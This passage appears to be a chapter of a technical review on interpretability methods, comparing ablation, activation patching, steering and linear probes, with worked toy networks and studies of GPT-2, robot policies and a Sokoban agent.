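The result of an ablation depends on the value the researcher substitutes for the component's own. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, take the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and are both 3 in the present observation, so f = 3. The table shows the results of several interventions and the gap between x₁ and x₂ under each. The gap is zero in normal operation, so its size measures how far an intervention departs from normal.

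| Intervention | New state | Gap | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set x₂ to zero | (3, 0) | 3 | 15.5 |
| Set x₂ to its mean | (3, 2) | 1 | 5.5 |
| Take x₂ from a random observation | (3, 0) to (3, 4) | 1.4 on average | 7.5 on average |
| Take both from the same random observation | (0, 0) to (4, 4) | 0 | 2 on average |
| Steer by adding 10 to x₁ | (13, 3) | 10 | 60.5 |

Ablating x₂ by itself changes f by 12.5, 2.5 or 4.5, depending on the replacement value. Zeroing x₂ shows that x₂ holds the second term at zero, which is true of the network but never makes a difference in play. Resampling both activations together produces only states that occur in play, but then the researcher cannot tell which activation mattered.

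Replacing an activation with zero is sometimes better than replacing it with its mean. If a buzzsaw detector outputs 1 in a tenth of frames and 0 in the rest, zero is its most common value, while its mean of 0.1 never occurs. Resampling always uses a value that has occurred, though that value may never have occurred alongside the other activations in the current run.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this mismatch is almost unavoidable. If the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent further out than the edge of the disc. For any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, some pair of natural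 points will combine to give a point outside the shape.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, mention two ways to reduce this problem: causal scrubbing, which resamples activations to keep a test close to natural states, and optimal ablation, which chooses the replacement value that causes the least distortion.

When steering, a researcher can add as much of a direction as it takes to change the output. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. Adding a large vector also lengthens the activation vector, so some researchers instead rotate activations towards the desired direction, which leaves their length unchanged. According to *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*, rotation works better than addition on several benchmarks, but the work that introduced it did not sufficiently examine whether it helps because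 it preserves length exactly. An activation of normal length can still be unnatural in other ways. For example, rotating (3, 3) to (4.24, 0) preserves its length but takes f from 3 to about 23.

### A patch through a dormant pathway

Activation patching looks safer than steering because every value it inserts comes from a real run. Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, however. If v is a vector of length 1, h the activations in the present run and h′ those in the other run, the patched activations are

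h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

so the reading along v comes from the other run and everything else stays the same. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can produce exactly the predicted output through a route that the network does not normally use.

The patch works only if the reading along v differs between the two runs and a change along v affects the output. These properties can come from two unrelated directions. The reading along a disconnected direction differs between the runs but has no effect on later layers, while a dormant direction has the same reading in both runs but would affect later layers if that reading changed. The sum of these directions has both properties.

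Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. We can patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

1. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) in the present run and (5, 0, 5) in the other.
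2. The readings along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so they differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding that much of v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

A researcher who believed that v stores x would have predicted an output of 5. But the difference between the runs came from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and the patch turned that difference into a change in h₂, which is zero for every input. No value of x produces the hidden activations (3, 2, 1).

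Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the previous section's task of completing a sentence about Mary and John. The correct name depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information. This method uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They searched both the hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream just after that layer.

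They measured how much each patch reduced the difference in logits between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the original difference. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the patched model, on average, gives the wrong name the higher logit. They also split each direction into a part that has no effect on later computation and a part that does. No part of the residual stream is without effect on every later component, so there they split the direction by its effect on the name mover heads.

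| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that affects later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction behaves as we would expect if the model uses it. Removing the part of it that the model ignores barely changes the effect of patching it, and patching the whole residual stream has a similar effect. In the MLP, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and patching all the activations slightly strengthens the model's preference for the correct name.

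The difference comes from the network's structure. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect the output. A search can therefore use many disconnected directions. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed at that position, so no earlier component can bypass a direction in it.

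When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, the search still succeeded, and the direction it found had a stronger effect than the one found with the original weights. A successful search in an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the layer has learned anything about the task.

The same pattern appeared in a larger model's recall of facts. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when the ignored part of the direction was removed. This may explain why a popular method of editing facts in a model's weights also works in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

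### Whether the patch is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such patches as discoveries about how the network represents information across many units. Natural activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will often have an ignored component.

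Wu and colleagues' counterexample is the direction (0, 0, 1) in the copying network, which is h₃, the direction Makelov and colleagues treat as the right answer. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When Wu and colleagues patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the second part, the output is only 1.8. The patch has lost 80 per cent of its effect, so the test appears to reject a direction that the network uses.

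This result depends on the vector's length. The test requires a length of 1, and after that adjustment the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected the adjustment to weaken the patch further, but it restores the full effect. It also restores the full effect for the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The network's single output responds to only one direction in the hidden layer, so removing the ignored part always leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that its labels are artificial, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the suspect direction the faithful one.

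The second objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2, where patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report that their own searches in another model succeed about 85 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, so one that shifts the logits by half is important even if it cannot change the answer alone.

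Neither side concludes that GPT-2 uses the MLP direction to track the names. They disagree about what a successful patch of this kind would mean. The reply shows that a direction can have an ignored part without the patch being an illusion. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with the whole layer, which does not depend on splitting the direction. If the MLP normally carried the position of the names, replacing all its activations with those from the other run should have changed the answer at least as much as replacing one direction.

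The two results could be reconciled if the layer contains two signals about the names that cancel out, since patching one direction would then disturb the balance. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because nearly every MLP between two components that communicate would have to contain such a pair. As the previous section described, some layers in language models do partly reverse each other's output, but exact cancellation throughout a model would be much more surprising.

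### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with those produced by three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, patching with distributed alignment search, and replacing activations with their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a small number of active features. All three methods moved the activations away from the natural distribution. Some departures do no harm, so Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid.

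The clearest harmless case is a change to the activations h that doesn't affect the next layer's output. If W is that layer's weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v has no effect downstream. In the opening example, raising x₂ alone creates a state that never occurs, but f stays the same.

A new combination of activations can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of one of them. Suppose one activation stores the agent's speed, and a second is positive whenever an enemy is near. When an enemy is near, the second is 1 at low speed and 3 at high speed, but later layers check only whether it is above zero. Patching a 1 into a high-speed run creates a new combination but doesn't change the behaviour, and the researcher can still correctly identify which activation signals the enemy.

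Whether it is harmless to take the network outside its training distribution depends on the claim being tested. A change that has no effect on the final output may still alter the layers in between, which matters to someone studying those layers. A researcher who wants to show that a direction has no effect has to push the activations along it, even if this takes the network outside that distribution.

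Harmful departures activate hidden pathways, Grant and colleagues' term for pathways that are inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a layer has three units, and the network answers A if the units' sum is above zero and B otherwise. Each class has two inputs. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each B input, hoping to turn it into an A.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
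|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce the answer A, so the output alone does not distinguish them. The first acts through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs, while the second acts through unit 1, which natural A inputs also use.

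To check the first patch, Grant and colleagues move the patched activations to the nearest point between the two natural A inputs. Unit 3 becomes inactive and the output returns to B, which they take as confirmation that the effect depended on an unnatural state. But the same correction undoes the second patch, which used an ordinary unit. Both patched states move to the midpoint of the two A inputs, where all three units are at zero, so the network would classify the average A input as B. An average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

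Some departures from natural activations have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third answer, C, and a number that represents context. With natural inputs, the network never answers C while this number is below 1. After the first patch, it answers A as intended if the number is below 0.75, but C if it is between 0.75 and 1. Similarly, an edit to an agent that seemed safe in the tested levels could cause an unrelated action in another level. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and checking the result in varied contexts.

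Grant and colleagues also propose a partial repair, which adds a penalty to the search for a direction. For each patch, they average the natural activations that have the intended combination of values, and the penalty grows with the patched state's distance from this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99 per cent. Directions that caused less divergence also transferred better to classes left out of the search. But the penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful departures, and they had no general method for telling the two apart.

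### Detecting success through the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Each pathway was inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but it could become active when an intervention produced an unusual state. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions across two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and choosing between "is" and "are".

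The distance between the altered activations and the nearest natural ones did not reliably show which interventions had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures ranked a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as farther from natural activations than a genuine one between 21 and 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The wrong-mechanism successes therefore tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, whereas the ordinary mechanism often needs a larger change.

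Their own detector restricts each unit downstream of the intervention to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In the opening example, max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) is zero in every natural run. Holding it at zero reduces f from 9.5 to 2, so this unit accounted for the extra 7.5. The detector scored between 82 and 100 per cent when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored between 39 and 70 per cent on the three larger models. A variant that also considers combinations did better in most of these cases, but not all.

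They also found that searching for a direction makes the problem worse. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of distributed alignment search's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these were of the more visible kind. A search optimised only for the right output will use any route that leads to it. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5 per cent.

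Planted pathways do not show how common natural ones are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successes from standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the most obvious directions, the result was the same in every model except Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task relied on out-of-range units.

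This is partly reassuring about ordinary patching. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their usual range, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination of their values was unusual. If natural pathways mostly involve unusual combinations, the check would have missed nearly all of them.

### Steering and ablation in Sokoban

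The same difficulties arise with the Sokoban agent, a network trained by reinforcement learning. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to read the direction in which a box or the agent will next move from each square of the board. They then steered the agent by raising the reading for a different direction, using the minimal edit described in the first section. The agent often kept to its original move if the target reading was too low, and became unstable and acted at random if it was too high.

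A measure that counted any change in behaviour as success would improve as the agent broke down, because random actions also change behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues counted only the changes they intended (the next section discusses the scores). They also had to find a separate intervention strength for each probe by trial. A target reading of 30 worked best for the direction of boxes, and 10 worked best for the direction of the agent.

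The smallest possible edit can still produce an unnatural state. In the opening example, the smallest change that raises x₁ by 2 leaves x₂ alone, and this change raises f by 9.5. Raising both is a larger change, but it keeps the network in a state like those it was trained on.

Something similar may have happened on the board. The steering altered only the square that the box or the agent occupied, while the activations for the other squares still described the old plan. The agent sometimes did not follow an edit that would have pushed a box into a hopeless position, and it usually returned to a better plan once the steering stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between the edited square and the rest of the board may cause these problems. They did not test this, and the agent might simply have recomputed a good plan from what it could see. Writing a complete, consistent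 alternative plan into the activations would help distinguish the two explanations.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an ablation of the same agent designed to avoid some of these problems. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected the channels and identified 59 "path channels", which mark the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a given direction. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information, such as the next action or the location of the targets.

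In one experiment, researchers set only a path channel's stored value from the previous step to zero, then let the network recompute the channel's activation from the observation and the other channels. They measured how far the share of levels the agent solved fell. This intervention stops the channel from carrying a plan from one step to the next, but keeps its activations closer to those it had in training than zeroing the channel throughout would. Zeroing it throughout would also remove what the channel computes from the current board, and the rest of the network would receive zeros where it had always received a signal.

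| Channels reset | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| Random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 non-path channels | 10.5% |

The second row rules out the explanation that the path channels matter more only because there are more of them. The third row also counts against the idea that any reset of this kind confuses the agent, since the same reset on the other channels did much less damage.

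The control resets the same number of non-path channels, but it does not match the size of the disturbance. A channel that stores little from step to step loses little when it is reset, so resetting the non-path channels probably left the network nearer its usual state than resetting the path channels did. A stricter control would compare resets that change the activations by the same amount. Training also never included resets of some channels but not others, so this ablation still takes the network outside its training conditions, though less far than a simple zero ablation would. The result is therefore better evidence that the agent stores its plan in the path channels than a zero ablation would have given.

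### One direction with several effects

Researchers often name a direction after what happens when they steer along it. If adding a vector makes a model's answers more negative in tone, they may call it the direction for negative sentiment. This relies on two assumptions that Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, takes from earlier work on language models. The first is that a vector's length represents the intensity of a concept, so adding more of the vector strengthens the same effect. The second is that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

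Hewitt used gradient descent to construct counterexamples to the assumptions that scaling a steering vector changes only the size of its effect and that adding two vectors combines their effects. In the first experiment, a single vector applied at four strengths steered a language model towards four different tasks, such as producing negative answers, with each strength producing only one task. In the second, two vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

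A network needs only three units to behave in the second way. Let p and q be the amounts of the two vectors, and let each of these units trigger one task:

- task 1: max(0, p − 2q)
- task 2: max(0, q − 2p)
- task 3: max(0, p + q − 1.5)

When p = 1 and q = 0, only the first unit is active, and when p = 0 and q = 1, only the second is. When both are 1, the first two units are at zero and the third is at 0.5. Someone who tested the vectors separately would have no reason to expect the third task.

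One objection is that gradient descent can find vectors that the network never uses, as it did in GPT-2's MLP. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives, such as the difference between two average activations, are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. He invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it in a way that excludes his examples. The closest definition in this literature requires steered activations to resemble natural ones, but Liu and Chen's results show that distance from natural activations is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the network is using its normal mechanism.

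The experiments show that a steering vector's effect can change with its strength, but not how often this happens with ordinary vectors, and Hewitt accepts that the network may use some directions linearly. One successful steering result is therefore not enough to infer a direction's meaning. All four effects of the first vector are equally real, and a researcher who had tried only one strength would have named the vector after whichever task appeared. Steering at several strengths, and in combination with other directions, can expose a mistaken name. Even a name that passes these tests needs support from unsteered runs before it can be taken to describe what the network normally does.

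## Directions that predict behaviour without causing it

Researchers also name directions after what the directions predict, such as a concept in the scene or the agent's next action. An alignment measure scores how closely a direction matches such a concept or action, or another direction. A direction can score highly and still have no effect on the agent's behaviour, or have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests.

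### What each alignment measure supports

Probe accuracy, the most common alignment measure, supports the claim that the activations contain information about a concept, but even this claim needs a baseline. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained probes on the robot policy π0.5. Its backbone processes the camera images and the written instruction. For the median concept, a probe on the backbone ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 99.8 per cent of the time. A probe on an untrained copy of the network still did so 87 per cent of the time, because the copy receives the same images and joint readings. In the action expert, the part that produces the movements, the untrained copy scored 51 per cent, which is about chance.

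A probe can also track something other than the concept in its label. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), another study of robot policies, describes a probe meant to report the position of the target object. If the target was always a red mug in the training data, the probe may report where the red mug is instead. Changing the instruction to ask for a blue bowl exposes the error. The paper calls a feature strongly decodable if the probe still gives the right answer after such a change, without retraining. It treats steerability as a separate property and tests it by shifting the activations along the probe's weights and comparing the result with the effect of a real change of input.

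A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where in the network the information affects behaviour. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the model Chameleon-7B scored 100 per cent at all 32 layers, but intervening along a single direction had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction was informative throughout the first 16 layers, so its accuracy narrowed the search but did not identify layer 5. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that decoding was perfect in a reward-trained language model even though small pushes had no effect.

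A second measure is the correlation between the agent's behaviour and h·v, the projection of its activations h onto a direction v. This correlation can be used to predict the agent's behaviour in similar play, but it does not show that activity along v causes that behaviour.

The third measure is the cosine between two directions u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between a probe's direction u and a second direction is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the second direction is another probe's weights, the cosine shows only how similar the two probes are. If it is the gradient of an action's logit, the cosine is evidence about cause, though only for small changes. A cosine of 0.26 then means that a small push along u changes the logit by 26 per cent as much as an equally long push along the gradient.

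### How large a cosine chance can produce

In a layer with many activations, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. If one direction is fixed and the other is chosen at random, with every orientation equally likely, we can rotate the axes so that the fixed direction lies along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so the cosine has a mean of 0. The squares of all d coordinates, one per activation, add up to 1 and have the same expected value, which must be 1/d, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

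For d = 1,024, the width of π0.5's action expert, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.031. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore more than three standard deviations from zero, but it is still a weak match, with an angle of 84 degrees between the two directions.

This calculation assumes that the researcher chose the direction without looking at its cosine. The best match among 4,096 random directions in a layer of this width would have a cosine of about 0.11. The calculation also assumes that all orientations are equally likely, which is often false for activations. Ahmed and colleagues found that, on the physical robot, all of π0.5's activation vectors shared an offset that made up 88 to 95 per cent of their length. Two such vectors would have a cosine of 0.77 to 0.90 even if they had nothing else in common. The researchers subtracted the average vector before looking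 for features.

### Reading a signal and writing it

A probe's weight vector is the direction that best reads a signal from the activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this direction can differ greatly from the one along which the activations move when the signal changes. They call the first direction a filter and the second a pattern. In brain recordings, which the paper is about, a filter is enough for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, because the device only needs to extract a signal accurately, but a surgeon needs to know which areas produce a function.

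Suppose that s measures how close a gap in the floor is and n measures the brightness of the scene. Two activations record them as

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. But x₂ contains no information about the gap, and its large weight serves only to cancel the brightness in x₁. When s rises, x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same, so the writing direction is (1, 0).

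Now let the logit for jumping be

y = x₁ + 2x₂ = s + 3n

The logit rises with s, as it should. Its gradient is (1, 2), and the cosine between the gradient and the probe is

(1 × 1 + (−1) × 2) / (√2 × √5) = −0.32

The table shows what happens when we add each direction to the activations.

| Direction added | Change in the probe's reading | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading direction, (1, −1) | +2 | −1 |
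| Writing direction, (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Gradient, (1, 2) | −1 | +5 |

Steering along a perfect probe's direction therefore makes the agent less likely to jump, even though a nearer gap makes it more likely to. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the agent avoids jumping at gaps. The three alignment measures also disagree. If s and n are independent and have equal variance, the probe is perfectly accurate and its reading correlates with the logit at +0.32, but its cosine with the gradient is −0.32.

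Haufe and colleagues give an example in which the useless activation has the larger weight. Two classes differ in their average on channel 1 but not on channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. They conclude that neither the size nor the sign of a filter's weight shows how a channel relates to the signal.

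They also prove a formula for converting one direction into the other. If w is the reading direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the writing direction is proportional to

a = Σw

Each entry of a is the covariance between one activation and the probe's reading. In the example, s and n are independent and each has variance 1, so Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and a = Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), as expected. The two directions coincide if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in practice.

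The writing direction, a, is a safer choice for steering. If the output is a linear function of the layer, y = g·x, then adding a to the layer changes the output by a·g. This equals the covariance between the probe's reading and the output, so steering along a always moves the output in the direction the observed correlation suggests. This guarantee fails if later layers are nonlinear or if some of the output's causes bypass the layer.

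Even when the observed correlation holds, it may not reflect the effect of s alone. Suppose that scenes tend to be darker near gaps, so that n falls by 0.5 for each unit that s rises. The activations then change by (0.5, −0.5), and the logit falls by 0.5. The writing direction now combines the effects of the gap and the darkness. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the direction from balanced examples, in which other concepts vary independently of the target concept.

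### Cosines depend on the units

The cosine of −0.32 also depends on how we scale the activations. Suppose we double every value of x₂ and halve the weight that the next layer gives it. The network's outputs stay exactly the same. A probe now needs weights of (1, −0.5) to read s, and the gradient becomes (1, 1). Their cosine is

(1 − 0.5) / (√1.25 × √2) = +0.32

The sign has reversed, although the network computes the same function and the probe gives the same readings. Steering by (1, −0.5) in the new units raises the logit by 0.5, whereas steering by (1, −1) in the old units lowered it by 1.

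A probe's weights and a gradient are both rates per unit of activation, so stretching an axis shrinks their components along it. The writing direction is a change in the activations themselves, so its component along that axis stretches too. Multiplying the gradient by such a change gives the same effect on the output in any units. Reporting how much a stated change in activations alters the output is therefore more informative than reporting the cosine between a probe and a gradient.

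Routine data preparation often determines the units. Researchers commonly divide each activation by its standard deviation before training a probe, which changes the axes' relative lengths. To apply the probe to the original activations, they must divide each weight by the corresponding standard deviation, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. A cosine computed with the unconverted weights can be quite different from one computed with the converted weights.

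### Reading and writing directions in language models

The same paper measured how much the two directions differ in practice. It trained 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two language models, to separate internal states it labels "recovering" from those it labels "failed". It then compared three directions: the probe's weights, the writing direction from Haufe and colleagues' formula, and the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

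The formula and the difference in averages gave almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. The probe's weights had a median cosine with the writing direction of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. These cosines are far above chance but correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees. The weights also changed more when each probe was retrained on a different part of the data. The median cosine between the least similar versions of a probe was 0.82 or 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the other two directions.

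*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tested directions from a family of methods that ranges from the probe to the difference in averages. It used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the kind of bird correlates with the background. The results improved steadily as the method got closer to the difference in averages. The paper's goal was to specify a concept, so its results are not evidence against using probes to detect one.

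*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds the 8 to 128 directions in a layer that have the largest effect on later computation, then trains a probe whose weights must stay within the space they span. These "causal probes" steered much better than ordinary probes, especially in early and middle layers, and often about as well as the difference in averages. They detected the concepts nearly as well as ordinary probes did. Much of what an ordinary probe adds to these directions therefore helps it predict the label but has little effect on the model.

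*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by ablation. It uses a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features and separates the features that matter to both the probe and the model's output from those that matter only to the probe. Ablating the shared features changed the model's answers much more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random features. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

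Some alignment measures help predict whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies steering vectors made by averaging the differences between pairs of contrasting examples. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences had a high cosine similarity with their average, and when the two classes overlapped less along the steering vector. The cosine similarity measures how closely the differences align with a shared direction. If they point in different directions, no single vector can represent the change from one class to the other.

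### Probes on the Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent lets us compare prediction and causation in a network trained by reinforcement learning. Besides the probes for box and agent direction, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes that predict the next box and the next target.

They measured prediction by the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct, with recall R, the share of actual cases that it finds:

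F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The causal effect is the share of steering attempts after which the agent's behaviour changed as intended. Steering with the direction probes also set the readings for all other options to zero. The average effect counts every attempted change. The best-case effect counts a situation as a success if at least one of three alternative directions works without pushing a box into an obviously hopeless position.

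| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average causal effect (%) | Best-case causal effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The box-direction probe is the best predictor, with over 90 per cent accuracy on box moves 50 steps ahead, and is by far the most effective for steering. Among the other probes, however, predictive performance is a poor guide to steering effect. The next-box probe's F1 score is 20 points higher than the next-target probe's, but its average effect is less than 1 point higher.

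Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent tends to resist changes that would ruin a level. This reason is sensible, but allowing several attempts would raise the score anyway. If three attempts were independent and each succeeded at the average rate, at least one would succeed in 87.0, 19.8, 15.6 and 13.2 per cent of cases, in the order of the table. These figures are close to the best-case scores, so the last column adds little evidence that hopeless positions explain most of the failures. It is also not directly comparable with a success rate from single attempts.

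### Steering channels instead of probes

The later study of the agent's channels shows that the agent uses its representation of its own future path more than the table alone suggests. Of the path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues identified, 20 are specific to boxes and 10 to the agent. They edited these channels directly in 10,000 situations and counted a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action they targeted. The table compares the results with the earlier best-case scores.

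| What they edited | Successful interventions (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7 |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Box-direction probe | 82.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7 |

For boxes, editing the channels works only slightly better than steering with the probe, but for the agent's own path it works more than twice as well. The agent does use information about its path, and the probe was a poor way of changing it. A weak steering effect may therefore result from a poor probe rather than from the agent not using the concept.

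Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes, which gave weight to channels that only correlate with the agent's path as well as to channels that carry it. Their minimal edit changes each activation in proportion to its weight in the probe, so it also alters irrelevant channels and may change the relevant ones too little. In the example with the gap, an edit along (1, −1) likewise changes x₂, which contains no information about the gap.

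The 53.2 per cent score probably understates the effect of the agent-movement channels. They matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the score also includes steps when it is. If two steps in five were pushes and the channels had no effect on those, their success rate on the remaining steps would be 89 per cent. The same correction would raise the probe's score to only 35 per cent, so the gap would remain.

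The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the probe scores come from hard levels, while the channel study mostly used medium-difficulty levels. The highest-scoring channels also aren't the most informative. The next-action channels pass the chosen move to the last part of the network, so editing them is almost the same as choosing the action, and they show little about how the agent chose it.

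### Steering whole routes

Bush, Chung and colleagues had much more success with probes on an agent of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained their own copy and used similar concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each probe also has a "never" option for squares where this will not happen again.

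They built 200 levels in which the agent can walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route to a target. Each set has 25 original designs, which they rotated and reflected to produce the rest. The agent normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from random, untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

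| Levels | Layer | Trained probe (%) | Random probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| Agent's route | 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 |
| Agent's route | 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, but their success varied greatly. For the agent's route, the standard deviation of the success rate across the five random probes was 33 to 38 percentage points, larger than the average in two of the three layers. Some random vectors must have worked much of the time, perhaps because disturbing the squares on the short route was enough to keep the agent off it. Without this control, a researcher might have attributed all the trained probes' success to what their directions represented.

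In Bush and colleagues' tests, the agent's route was easier to change than the box's, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues found the box-direction probe far more effective than the agent-direction probe. Differences between the tests could explain this. Bush and colleagues' levels always offer a second workable route that the agent can walk without pushing a box, which is when the agent-movement channels matter. They also edited several squares at once, so their changes amounted to a more consistent alternative plan. When they left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square and report that simply adding the probe's vector was not enough on hard levels.

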